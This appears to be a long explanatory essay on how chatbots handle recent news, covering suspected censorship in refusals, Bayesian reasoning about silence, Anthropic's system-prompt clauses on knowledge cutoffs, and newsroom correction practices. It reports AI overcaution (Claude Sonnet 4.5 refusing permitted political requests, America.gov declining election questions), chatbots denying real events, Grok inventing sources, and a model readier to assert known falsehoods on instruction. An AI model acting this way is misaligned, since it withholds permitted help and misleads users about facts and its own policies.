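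The study can't show why the models behaved this way, and its results don't closely match each country's speech laws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive countries. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every requested flyer against Erdoğan, even though Turkey enforces its laws. The models seem more likely to have learned to associate certain subjects with trouble than to have learned a rule about foreign law. The refusal rates also don't carry over to questions about today's events, because the researchers asked for political material rather than facts about the news and tested the underlying models through developer interfaces.

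A government's censorship can also reach a chatbot through its training data. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Nature*. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that it isn't generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. If the state has already censored the Chinese-language text a model learns from, the model can pick up the omissions without anyone at the AI company intending it.

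America.gov, a US government chatbot, stopped answering some political questions on 29 September 2026, the day it launched. It uses Gemini and Grok to help people find federal services and information. When the Associated Press asked it about the 2020 presidential election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, it at first answered that official sources showed no widespread fraud that had changed the outcome. Its answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, according to *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026). It then said it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply when asked whether Congress had impeached Trump or a court had convicted him of felonies.

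The refusals were inconsistent. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026), Lotz reports getting a refusal at about 9.15 the next morning, while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Joe Biden had won. In Florida, rewording the question changed the response. By the time Lotz's article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering again. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot had also continued to contradict Trump on other subjects. Asked on 30 September whether inflation under Biden had been the worst ever, it said no and cited official figures.

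Experts gave Lotz both innocent and less innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that questions near a model's limit on political topics might be answered or refused by chance, that Gemini and Grok might handle them differently, or that some users were seeing stored answers up to two hours old. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an AI evaluation organisation, agreed that chance could be the explanation but said that the guardrails might also be aligning the answers with what the president or his party wanted. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The agency responsible didn't immediately answer questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot told Axios it couldn't share its instructions.

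The refusals began during the launch event, just after reporters had noticed the awkward answers, and that timing is hard to explain by chance alone. An outsider can only guess, but it would fit the timing better if someone had changed an instruction, the change had taken effect unevenly, and someone had later relaxed it. A service for passport and benefit questions may reasonably decline political commentary, although who won an election is a matter of official record.

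### How a silence becomes evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how sensible people can draw opposite conclusions from the same missing answer. Let S mean that somebody is suppressing the news and N that the assistant gives no answer. Then

P(S | N) = P(N | S) × P(S) / [P(N | S) × P(S) + P(N | not S) × (1 − P(S))]

Suppose that, before asking, a user thinks there is a 5% chance of suppression, and that a suppressing assistant would stay silent 90% of the time. The numbers in this example are invented. If the assistant stays silent, how likely the user then thinks suppression is depends on how often they expect an assistant to stay silent for innocent reasons.

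| Chance of silence without suppression | Probability of suppression after a silence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 80% | 6% |

Someone who assumes that a chatbot has the latest news, as a news site does, might see only a 2% chance that it would fail to answer if nothing were being suppressed. When it does fail to answer, they will think suppression likely. Someone who knows about training cutoffs and failed searches might put that chance at 80% for an event an hour old, so a missing answer will barely change their mind. The two reach different conclusions because they differ in what they know about chatbots, not because either has reasoned badly.

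Understanding cutoffs doesn't dispel every suspicion, however. The user who compared Meta AI's replies found that it gave no information about the shooting but good information about a later event that helped the other candidate. An old cutoff would rarely produce that combination. If the probability of seeing it without suppression is 5%, even an expert on language models would end up with a 49% probability of suppression.

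Judging by these figures, suspicion may also grow as chatbots improve. Chatbots now rarely decline questions about the news, so a refusal stands out, and users can less easily attribute it to chatbots' general unreliability. When Meta AI declined to answer in 2024, other chatbots often did the same, so its reply would look stranger today.

The assumed 90% chance that a suppressing assistant stays silent may be too high, since DeepSeek's V3 refused outright in only about 4% of the cases in which it censored. If a suppressing assistant stays silent 4% of the time and otherwise gives a smooth but evasive answer, the user who put the chance of innocent silence at 2% should put the chance of suppression at about 10%, not 70%. People who expect censorship to take the form of silence will therefore overestimate how strongly silence indicates it.

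Deliberate silence can also have different motives. Suppose the user starts by giving a cautious policy like Meta's a probability of 15%, political suppression 5% and ordinary failure 80%. Suppose also that either kind of deliberate silence would produce the pattern in Meta AI's replies 90% of the time, and ordinary failure would produce it 5% of the time. After seeing the pattern, the user should put the cautious policy at 61%, suppression at 20% and ordinary failure at 18%. The user is right to conclude that somebody probably chose the silence. But the policy is still three times as likely as suppression, because both would produce the pattern equally often.

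### What people infer from hidden moderation

Social media users have long faced a similar puzzle. Shadowbanning means secretly silencing a user or reducing the visibility of their posts. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) explains that operators do this when they expect people to get round an open ban. According to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), platforms also show "borderline" posts to fewer people, usually without telling the author, and have often denied shadowbanning. Users who know that such measures exist, and that they won't be told when one applies, have to rely on indirect signs.

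Users who believe they have been shadowbanned most often infer it from a drop in engagement. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey in which 44% of these users had done so. Another 42% had checked from a second account whether their posts were visible, which is a better test, though it can miss a reduction in reach that leaves posts visible.

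Ibrahim and Girmay examined whether TikTok was hiding one side of three political disputes. For most of April 2026, they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour and divided them by each account's number of followers. When they pooled all 556,946 readings, one side seemed to have less reach, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. But a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so the readings were far from independent. When the researchers treated each account as one observation, the gap almost disappeared, and differences in audience size and language explained the rest. The study rules out moderate or large suppression of the accounts it followed, though it could have missed a small effect or the demotion of single posts.

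People can easily make the same mistake with chatbots. The three accounts that accused Meta AI of censorship had posted the same screenshot. Even if a million people see it, it is still only one observation, and it comes from someone who chose to post it. People rarely share conversations in which the assistant answered normally, as Meta AI did when three PolitiFact staff members repeated the users' questions on 29 and 30 July.

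Unlike a shadowbanned user, who loses an audience, a chatbot user who gets no answer can usually find one elsewhere within a minute. This makes a missing answer easier to check than a shadowban, but it may also make it more suspicious, because the user can see that the news was available.

### Evidence that a censor would find hard to fake

An assistant that replies "I have a knowledge cutoff" is usually telling the truth, but the sentence does little to settle whether it is hiding something. New evidence E changes the odds of suppression by the ratio

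P(E | S) / P(E | not S)

An assistant designed to conceal a story can mention its cutoff as easily as an honest one can. The statement is then about equally likely whether or not the assistant is suppressing the story, so it barely changes the odds of suppression. It may still help a user who has never heard of cutoffs see that assistants often have innocent reasons for not answering, but only if the user believes it. When the assistant's other answers contradict the statement, as Meta AI's did, it makes the user more suspicious.

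Evidence is more persuasive when an honest system would produce it easily and a censor rarely would. A user can get some evidence of this kind by asking a similar question about the other political side. Zelly Martin, whom Širovnik interviewed, asked Meta AI in April 2024 who won the 2020 election, and it replied in English that it was still improving in languages other than English. On 1 August it told Martin that Biden was the presumptive Democratic nominee, though he had left the race. Such failures on questions about Democrats are hard to reconcile with a plan to help Harris.

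Suppose an assistant fails to answer a question about one candidate, and the user puts the probability of partisan suppression at 70%. The user then asks an equally recent question about the rival, and the assistant fails to answer that too. If the chance of the second failure is 80% when a technical fault caused the first and 10% when partisan suppression did, the probability of suppression falls to about 23%. The questions have to match in date and prominence, and the user should repeat them, because America.gov gave different people different answers on the same morning. Equal treatment is evidence only against favouritism, since a company could silence its assistant about both candidates.

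A record of the search helps when the user can check it. Meta AI's statement that it had searched and found nothing convinced none of the people who posted the screenshot, and gave them nothing to verify. If the reply had listed the query, the time and the pages returned, they could have run the same query. A company could invent such a record, but would risk thousands of users finding that the results didn't match. Without the time, an honest record could look false to someone who searched later.

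Links to outside sources are probably the best evidence that an assistant isn't hiding a story, and they are easy to provide. An assistant built to do so would defeat its purpose by telling the user where to read about the story. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told PolitiFact that chatbots should link to authoritative sources on the election. An assistant that knows nothing about an event can still link to a news agency's front page. Links are less convincing if they lead only to sites the user already distrusts or to pages that omit the story.

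When an assistant withholds answers because of a policy, it should say so openly. Meta AI could have said that Meta had restricted its answers about the shooting while the facts were unclear, and then linked to news reports. Some users would have objected to the policy after learning that the silence was deliberate, but they would have been arguing about a policy Meta had admitted to, instead of one they had discovered after being given an excuse. Such an admission is credible because it does the company some harm. Anthropic accepts similar harm when it instructs Claude, in its prompt, not to deny that two Claude models had been suspended.

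The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a policy or government pressure has shaped a refusal, and to name the restriction. Since 2024, on the Board's recommendation, Meta has told people when it removed their posts because of a government request. For chatbots, the notice should come from the software that applies the restriction. If the model writes the notice, it may describe a policy that the model doesn't apply consistently, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited a policy against criticising political figures but was willing to criticise some of them.

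US regulators are also concerned about concealment. Calvert (2026) reports in *Chilling Political Dissent* that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a proposed policy against AI companies that "surreptitiously" train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert considers the policy's premise speculative. Still, if an assistant stated a limit openly, users and regulators could test its answers against that limit.

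### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of this reduces suspicion of censorship. Researchers have studied how people react to refusals, but to answer other questions.

In the closest study, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans saw a series of 18 questions with prepared answers, some right and some wrong. Most participants also saw refusals, and about half of these people were given a reason for each one, either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information it found conflicted. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, too little to distinguish from chance. Participants were less satisfied with even an explained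 refusal than with a wrong answer, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones.

These results suggest that users grow dissatisfied with "I couldn't find enough information" when it is repeated, which matters during a fast-moving story, when a user may ask several times in an hour. But the researchers left out politics and other polarising topics, and did not include suspicion of censorship among their main measures. Dissatisfaction differs from suspicion because a user can be annoyed by a refusal but believe the reason for it, or accept it politely while suspecting a cover-up.

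In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people how transparent a chatbot's refusals seemed. The chatbot was refusing possibly harmful requests, such as those involving privacy or offensive language. Replies that gave general information without the risky details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. For breaking news, an assistant might do the equivalent by giving the confirmed background and saying which part is missing. Whether this would also make people less inclined to suspect concealment is untested.

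An experiment on that question would have participants ask an assistant about a recent political event and vary the reply, from a bare refusal to one with a cutoff date, a dated search record, links or a policy notice. Participants would then say how likely they thought it was that somebody was hiding the answer. Some events would embarrass the participant's own side and others the opposing side, and some of the assistants would really be withholding the news. A wording that reassured users equally whether or not the assistant was withholding news would help censors, so a useful wording would lower suspicion of the honest assistants and leave it high for the others.

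## How developers tell assistants to describe the gap

Developers write some of an assistant's wording about its own limits in the system prompt. Anthropic has published Claude's system prompts since August 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). Successive versions show how the company has tried to stop Claude from calling real news false.

### Two years of Claude's cutoff clause

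Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) archives prompts from July 2024 to April 2026. Newer prompts are on separate pages for each model. The passage on the knowledge cutoff changed as follows.

| Prompt | Stated cutoff | Instruction about later events |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5, July 2024 | April 2024 | None |
| Sonnet 3.5, September 2024 | April 2024 | Never call them unverified or rumours; mention the cutoff |
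| Sonnet 3.5, October 2024 | April 2024 | Discuss them without confirming or denying that they happened |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | January 2025 | Neither agree with nor deny claims about them |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | May 2025 | The same, and suggest turning on web search |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | May 2025 | The same, and say explicitly that answers may be outdated |
| Opus 5, July to November 2026 | May 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny what it cannot verify without a search |

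Willison remarked in August 2024 that Anthropic had apparently written some lines in the prompts to correct annoying behaviour. The September rule against calling news a rumour looks like one of these. The attempt on Trump's life and the start of Harris's campaign both came that July, three months after Claude's cutoff, so Claude had recently had plenty of chances to make this mistake.

The ban on calling a report "unverified" prevents a misunderstanding, since most people will take the word to mean that nobody has verified the report. An assistant can truthfully say "I can't verify this", which describes only the assistant. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the ban to suggesting that an event only "allegedly" happened, explaining that Claude "can't know either way".

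### An informed person from the cutoff month

Every version tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from the cutoff month would. Opus 5 is told to answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" when talking to someone from today's date, which the software fills in. Someone who had spent the six months since May at an Antarctic base would know a lot about the world up to then, but would also know that it was now November and expect to have missed things. Answering like that person should help a model avoid Gemini 3's mistake of treating the end of its data as the present.

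The comparison makes the model seem better informed than it is, though. An informed person in May 2026 had followed that spring's news, but the model's knowledge of events had already become sparse by then, as Shankar's quiz suggested for Opus 5.

These instructions leave a gap for events shortly before the cutoff. Suppose somebody asks Opus 5 about a bridge that collapsed in April 2026. The rule against denial covers only events after May. An informed person in May would have heard of a major collapse in April, so a model that plays this person well, but doesn't remember the collapse, may conclude that it didn't happen. But this close to the cutoff, failing to remember an event is little evidence against it.

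In one prompt, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 3.5, which had a cutoff at the start of December 2024, to answer questions about events very close to that date, such as Trump's election, but to add that its information might be limited. The Opus 5 prompt has no such instruction.

The other way is to state a cutoff earlier than the end of the training data. In January 2026 the prompt for Haiku 4.5 put its reliable cutoff at the end of January 2025, although its training data ran to July 2025, according to Anthropic's help page. Opus 4.5 had a margin of about three months. With a margin like this, the rule against denial takes effect roughly where the model's knowledge becomes patchy. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that both published dates for Fable 5.1 are June 2026, which leaves no margin. A margin of a few months seems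 better, because its only drawback is some needless hedging about events the model does remember.

### The rule to neither confirm nor deny

Telling Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its training cutoff prevents premise denial. It also prevents Claude from endorsing a hoax by agreeing with whatever the user claims.

Claude can follow the instruction to "neither confirm nor deny" a claim without repeating that phrase to users, some of whom might think it sounds like an official guarding a secret. Claude isn't withholding the answer; it doesn't know, and Anthropic tells it to say so. Asked whether a minister has resigned, Claude could reply, "I can neither confirm nor deny that." It could also follow the rule by saying, "I can't tell whether that happened. My information ends in May 2026 and I haven't searched." Unlike the first reply, the second explains why Claude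 can't answer.

The objection was stronger against Anthropic's older wording. The October 2024 prompt let Claude discuss an event at length without confirming that it had occurred or repeating Claude's cutoff date, so a user could read several paragraphs and never learn why Claude was being noncommittal. The May 2025 prompts added that Claude should not say why it "cannot or will not help", since explanations came across as "preachy and annoying". Anthropic presumably had harmful requests in mind, but the line also covers inability, and without an explanation a user can't tell whether Claude is unable or unwilling to help. The Opus 5 prompt doesn't contain that line.

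A better objection is that the rule treats all later claims alike. A neutral reply is fine when a user mentions that a parliament has passed its budget, but absurd when a user says that the Moon has split in two, since general knowledge counts heavily against that claim. But the capture of Maduro and the killing of Charlie Kirk also sounded improbable, and several chatbots made mistakes because they trusted that impression. Claude could instead say that such a claim would be extraordinary if true and needs to be checked.

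Other instructions can conflict with the rule. The May 2025 prompts also included a warning that a user's message "may contain a false statement or presupposition", which Claude should check if uncertain. With search off, Claude can check a premise only against its memory, which leads it back to denying recent news. The two instructions conflict on questions like Wired's, which took the capture of Maduro for granted.

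The rule does not always work. It was in the prompts that Anthropic published in May and August 2025, but later that year Brave's staff could still reproduce the denial of Kirk's death in the official Claude chatbot.

### Pointing to search, and when to mention the cutoff

In October 2024, Anthropic could only have Claude refer people to "more reliable up-to-date information". By November 2025, Claude could suggest turning on the web search tool. This gives users a specific next step, but they have to turn on the tool themselves, and the search may still fail to find the story.

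Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) deals with a related error, in which an assistant says it can't get information that one of its tools could find. The list of tools that Claude sees at first is incomplete, so it must look for others before saying that something is unavailable, just as it should check before making such claims about recent events. If a user asks "did my team win last night", for example, Claude should find out which team they mean and then fetch the score.

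All the recent prompts also tell Claude to mention its cutoff only when relevant. Otherwise, it might add a warning about training data to an unrelated answer, such as a soup recipe. Anthropic once went further with Haiku 3.5, limiting caveats to one sentence per reply.

Claude has to recognise when the date matters, which can be difficult. It is obvious for a question about this morning's vote, but not for one about how many countries belong to an alliance, even if one joined last month. The prompts specifically mention officeholders, for whom Claude should give its latest information and add that it may be outdated. The Opus 5 prompt also covers anything that newer information "could" supersede. Read literally, this includes prices, laws, sports records and most of science, and would fill replies with the caveats that Anthropic wants kept brief.

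A sensible reading would take into account how fast a fact tends to change. If facts of some kind change at random, once every T months on average, the chance that one has changed in the t months since the cutoff is

1 − e^(−t/T)

If heads of government serve four years on average, the chance that a given one has been replaced after six months is about 12%, which justifies a short warning. The chance that a fuel price updated weekly has changed in that time is nearly 100%, so the old figure is useless without a search. The chance that a country's capital has changed is close to zero, so a warning would only distract.

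A stated cutoff can cause confusion even when it is correct. Users can switch models during a conversation, so one reply may give January as the cutoff and the next may give May. Anthropic warns Claude that a different date in an earlier message may still be accurate. Without this warning, Claude might tell the user that the earlier date was wrong when it was correct.

### Notices about single events

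Sometimes Anthropic gives Claude the missing fact. The May 2025 prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 include a notice that Trump beat Harris in November 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025, with an instruction to mention this only when relevant.

Oddly, both events came before the models' stated cutoff, the end of January 2025. The news tests by Pęzik and colleagues suggest why Anthropic included them, since Sonnet 4 had almost no information about the month of the inauguration. Its training data also included four years of text that called Joe Biden the president. The notice corrected a fact that the stated cutoff should have covered, so Anthropic was in effect admitting that it had set the cutoff too late.

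Anthropic has not used the notice consistently. It appears in the early 2026 prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but is missing from those for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, Opus 4.7 no longer needed it because its cutoff was January 2026. But Opus 4.6 had a cutoff of May 2025, four months after the inauguration, so by that reasoning it didn't need the notice either. Perhaps Anthropic found in testing that some models still got the president wrong.

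The notice in the Opus 5 prompt about the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more careful than the election notice. It gives the dates of the release, the suspension and the return, and says the US Department of Commerce lifted its export controls on 30 June 2026. It also tells Claude that it knows of these events "only from this notice", that things may have changed since, and that it should confirm the suspension "matter-of-factly" if asked. The election notice calls Trump the "current president" without dating the statement, so the statement would become false without any sign that it was out of date.

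Willison (2026) reads the suspension notice as a way to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about the export controls. The notice appears in all three published versions of the Opus 5 prompt, from July to November.

### When the news is about the developer

The usual rule is hard to apply when an assistant is asked about its own developer's conduct. "I can't confirm or deny that Anthropic suspended two models" would fairly describe what Opus 5 learned in training, but coming from Anthropic's own product it would sound like a company protecting itself. Anthropic apologized to customers for the suspension on Fable 5's launch page, so many of the people who asked about it would already have known the answer. A denial would be worse, because it would make them doubt everything else Claude told them about the company.

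However, the notice makes Anthropic the only source on an event in which it took part. It tells Claude to refer users to Anthropic's statement for anything further and, if Claude can't search, to Anthropic's site. That is reasonable for the date access returned, but less so for the dispute over the export controls, which the notice tells Claude to treat like any other political topic, with a fair account and no personal opinions. Without search, Claude has only Anthropic's version to base that account on. A link to a news agency's report would help.

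A model also can't check a notice about events after its cutoff. Another passage in the Opus 5 prompt explains that Anthropic's safeguards redirect some questions from Fable to Opus 5. Telling users about such restrictions is good practice, and the passage includes a quotation from Anthropic's blog that Claude can cite. The quotation names Opus 5 as the model that takes over, but the same sentence on the launch page names Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic probably updated the name to suit its current products, which is harmless enough, but Claude could present the altered sentence as a direct quotation. The passage also still called the situation "very recent!" in November, five months after Fable 5's launch.

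These slips are minor, but a developer could insert a serious falsehood in the same way. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts instructing it to assert claims it knew to be false. When a claim concerns something after the cutoff, the model has no training data to check it against. Publishing the notices therefore matters because it lets outsiders check them.

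### Why notices cannot cover the news

Anthropic doesn't include the suspension notice in every model's prompt. The Opus 5 prompt updated on 9 November 2026 has it, but the Opus 4.7 prompt of the same date doesn't. Opus 4.7's cutoff is January 2026, so with search off it should neither confirm nor deny that Anthropic suspended two models in June.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also omits the notice. That model's training data end in June 2026, after the suspension began and just before access returned on 1 July, so they could cover Anthropic's withdrawal of the models but not their return. The prompt does include a useful general rule that Claude should say it doesn't know "rather than guessing" when it has no real basis for a fact.

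Covering the news in general this way would be impractical, and web search already provides that coverage. The suspension notice is about 140 words long, so ten like it a day for six months would come to about 250,000 words. The software would have to send all of them with every conversation, and somebody would have to keep revising them as stories developed.

The choice of events would also be contentious. If a developer inserted news about one election candidate and left out equally big news about the rival, its assistant would show the same pattern that made Meta AI's users suspicious. Anthropic seems aware of the general danger of uneven treatment. By 30 October 2026, days before the US midterm elections, it had told Opus 5 to treat politicians of every side alike, and to let answers differ only where the facts do, including "how much is known about each". Training data alone can leave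 an assistant with more information about one candidate, if that candidate's biggest news comes just before the cutoff and the rival's comes just after.

Notices suit a few facts that many users will ask about, that the model is likely to get wrong, and that won't change much. The result of a presidential election and the end of a suspension qualify, but a continuing war would not because the facts keep changing.

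### What the published prompts leave out

The published clauses apply to only some of Claude's replies. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other, unpublished versions. Willison asked Fable 5.1 where its unpublished instructions came from, and it described extra blocks that the software adds for each feature, including guidelines on web search and citations. A model's account of its own prompt may be wrong, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's description.

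For questions about today's news, the search instructions matter most. A user posted what are purportedly some of them online, in Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*. According to this text, Claude must search before it answers any factual question about the present-day world, and its confidence "is not an excuse to skip search". If the text is genuine, this instruction would fit the high search rate that Amani and colleagues measured for Claude. But nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the text is accurate or still in use.

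The published prompts don't apply to Claude's developer interface. A company that builds a product on Claude has to write its own instructions about dates and recent events, or the model will have none. Researchers who test Claude through that interface, as the Oversight Board did, also test it without the published instructions.

### OpenAI, xAI and Google Search

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, last revised in October 2026. The first version, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The 2025 version advised models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. In January 2026, ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured, a confident wrong answer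 of the kind the first version ranked last.

A rule about uncertainty works only if the model can detect its own uncertainty. Elbadry and colleagues found that the usual signs of uncertainty hardly distinguish outdated answers from current ones, so a model can follow such a rule and still deny recent events. Anthropic's clauses depend on dates, which makes them cruder but better suited to this problem. Claude can work out that November comes after May regardless of how confident it is about who governs Venezuela.

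xAI took nearly the opposite approach in the prompts it published for Grok in 2025. It told the model that its knowledge was continuously updated and had no strict cutoff. At most, this is true of what Grok can find by searching. It is false of the model's memory, and it removes a good reason for the model to doubt an old fact.

In 2020 Google introduced a notice for searches without many great matches. In 2021 it added another for breaking news, which tells people that the results are "changing quickly" and that reliable sources can take time to publish on a new topic. Both notices describe the search results, which the software can measure, without addressing whether the event happened. The second also gives people a reason to come back later.

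A chatbot that has just searched has the same kind of information, including how many reports it found and how recent they are. It could tell a user, "Reports about this are changing quickly, and the newest one I found is 20 minutes old." In the first hour of a story, that would be more useful than a sentence about training data, because the cutoff is no longer the main reason for the gap.

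## How newsrooms report unsettled facts and correct mistakes

News agencies and broadcasters have to publish during the first hour of a story, when some of what they hear is wrong, and the larger ones have written rules for doing so. Their method, provisional reporting, is to publish what they know so far, give its source and time, and say that it may change. An assistant can do most of this in a reply. The way newsrooms correct mistakes is harder to copy, because an assistant makes its mistakes in private conversations that the user may never reopen.

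### Who said it, and when

The Associated Press (2024), a news agency whose reports other outlets republish, tells its journalists to attribute anything that somebody could reasonably dispute. Just after a disaster, that covers nearly everything. If the count later changes, "Police said that four people had died" is still true, provided police did say it, but "four people died" may not be. The attribution must also help readers judge the source, so the agency doesn't allow "a source said" on its own and suggests something like "a senior official in the British Foreign Office".

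Reuters' *Standards & Values* forbids journalists to write "sources" when they have only one. Grok made a worse sourcing error after Charlie Kirk's death, when it attributed a false rumour about the gunman to three news organisations that had never reported it.

An older Reuters handbook, archived in 2011, warns that "claimed" and even "according to" can suggest that the journalist doubts the source. "Said" doesn't have this problem. The ban on "allegedly" in Anthropic's 2024 prompt for Claude reflects a similar view.

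Newsrooms hold claims that have too little support. The Associated Press routinely wants more than one source when the sources are anonymous, and it holds the story while reporters look for others. Reuters tells its staff that "It's better to be late than wrong." The BBC's *Breaking News* (2009), guidance for its website, generally called for two independent sources but allowed a single reliable one if the story said what that source was.

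Whether reports are independent matters more than how many there are. Suppose the odds that a rumour is true are 1 to 20, and that each independent report multiplies those odds by ten. One report raises the probability from about 5% to 33%, and a second raises it to 83%. If 20 websites repeat one agency's story, they count as one report and the probability stays at 33%. An assistant that counts search results will therefore be far too confident, so it needs to check where each page got its information.

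Reuters makes an exception for rumours that are moving a financial market. Its journalists should tell readers why prices are changing and try to verify or disprove the rumour, and in extreme cases they may publish before doing either. An assistant is in a similar position when a user asks about a rumour, because the user has already heard it and leaving it out of the reply would protect nobody.

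Reuters also tells reporters to "Be explicit about what you don't know." Many outlets do this with two lists, headed "what we know" and "what we don't know". If the second list includes the cause of an explosion, readers can see that the reporters looked for the cause and couldn't establish it. When a chatbot refuses to answer, users can't see whether it looked for an answer, which is partly why they suspect it is hiding something.

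IPSO's *Guidance on reporting major incidents* allows the British newspapers and websites that this press regulator oversees to publish eyewitness accounts before officials confirm them, but they must show that the accounts are unconfirmed. During a scare at London's Oxford Circus in 2017, express.co.uk ran a headline about a gunman running amok. People had reported hearing shots, but there was no gunman, and the report would have been acceptable if it had been labelled unconfirmed. Mail Online quoted a social media post about a lorry that police had supposedly surrounded. It should have checked the date, because the post was several days old.

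Reuters' older handbook requires reporters to say in every story when the events happened. For a big story, Reuters first sends an alert of about 80 characters that includes the source. A report of about two paragraphs follows, ideally within five minutes, and a fuller update of up to 200 words within another half hour. Each later update has a number and a line on what has changed. The text gets longer only as reporters learn more, which would be a good habit for chatbots too. For example, an assistant that has found two facts about an explosion should write two or three sentences.

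### Wikipedia's current-event notice

Wikipedia resembles an AI assistant more than a news agency does, because it has no reporters and depends on what others publish. Its editors can place a notice at the top of an article about an unfolding event. In a copy on the Koha Wiki, a site for users of library software, the notice warns that "initial news reports may be unreliable" and that even the latest edits may lag behind events. Like Google's notice about fast-changing search results, it doesn't suggest that the event may not have happened.

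The notice is the same for every event, so it doesn't show readers which sentences are uncertain. An assistant writes a new reply each time and can be more specific. For instance, it can say that police have confirmed the explosion but not the number of deaths.

Wikipedia's "Don't jump the gun" page advises editors to wait until sources have confirmed the details, because an encyclopedia doesn't need to report news as it happens. Most readers never notice the delay, but someone who asks a chatbot a question will notice if it doesn't reply. An assistant should therefore leave out the doubtful claim and give the rest of the answer.

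### Early reports of the Texas floods

In July 2025, floods killed more than a hundred people in the Hill Country of central Texas. The Texas Tribune's *In Texas region prone to catastrophic floods, questions grow* (2025) reported that at least 75 people had died in Kerr County, a figure local officials gave on Sunday afternoon. Surrounding counties had confirmed at least 15 more deaths, for a total of at least 90. A reader on Monday could tell where the main figure came from, how old it was and that it might rise.

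Reporting "at least" a certain number of deaths is safe only if the count can't fall. After a disaster, the first counts are often very low and the estimates that follow can be much too high, so the BBC told its website staff to treat death tolls from outside sources with caution. Every Casualty's *How do casualty recorders deal with disagreement between sources?* suggests either using the most reliable source or giving a range from the lowest figure to the highest. A range is more open about the disagreement, but one careless source can make it much wider. A range can also make an old figure and a new one look as if they conflict, so each figure needs a timestamp.

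Counts of missing people are even less reliable. CFJC Today's *Texas officials are trying to figure out who's really missing* (2025) reports an estimated 161 missing, in addition to at least 120 confirmed deaths, and warns that the estimate may be less precise than it looks. After the 2023 fire on Maui, Hawaii, 1,100 people were feared missing, but the death toll was 102. An assistant that added the missing to the dead in Texas would have reported a total of 281, a figure no official had given.

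An early report that two girls had been rescued from a tree during the Texas floods was false. The local journalist Louis Amestoy published the five-paragraph story, citing unnamed "witnesses" and "sources on the ground". According to PolitiFact, he was busy with other flood coverage and meant to add details such as names later. A few hours after publication, the county sheriff told him the story wasn't true. Amestoy retracted it and put a note at the top that began, "Like everyone, we wanted this story to be true".

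The story cited sources, but readers had no way to judge who they were or whether they had seen anything. They might all have been repeating one rumour. An assistant that searched during those hours could have found a recent report by a local journalist, which is usually a good source for local news. Hu and colleagues found that models rely heavily on where a text was published, so many would probably have treated the report as true. A careful reply would have mentioned the weak sourcing: "One local site reports a rescue and cites witnesses it doesn't name." That sentence would have been true before the retraction, and afterwards it would still have accurately described the site's first report.

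### Updates and corrections

Whether a newsroom publishes an update or a correction depends on whether the original sentence was accurate when it was published. If a death toll rises from 75 to 90 because searchers have found more bodies, the newsroom publishes an update. If officials had said 57 and a reporter typed 75, it should publish a correction. Reuters' *Criteria 6.5*, a copy of the agency's corrections policy, makes finer distinctions, and the examples below are partly adapted from it.

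| Reuters' label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Update | The story has moved on | Searchers find more bodies |
| Refile | A slip that misleads nobody | "President Georeg Bush" |
| Corrected | An error that changes the meaning or harms the story's credibility | "Guilty" for "not guilty" |
| Corrected, official | The source admits that its own information was wrong | A ministry revises a figure it had miscounted |
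| Withdrawal | The story is too flawed to repair | A rescue that never happened |

Reuters doesn't let its journalists overwrite a mistake with an update. After a correction, the next update gets a new story number, so the corrected version stays visible. If the error began in an earlier update, journalists must identify that update in the correction.

A line at the top of a corrected story must say exactly what was wrong, as in "Corrects month measured by housing data to June instead of July." The Associated Press requires the word "correction", bans softer terms such as "fixes" and "recasts", and allows the notice to go at the bottom of the story. According to the Concord Monitor (2025), online outlets typically put corrections at the top or bottom of the story, whereas newspapers used to print them in a box the next day.

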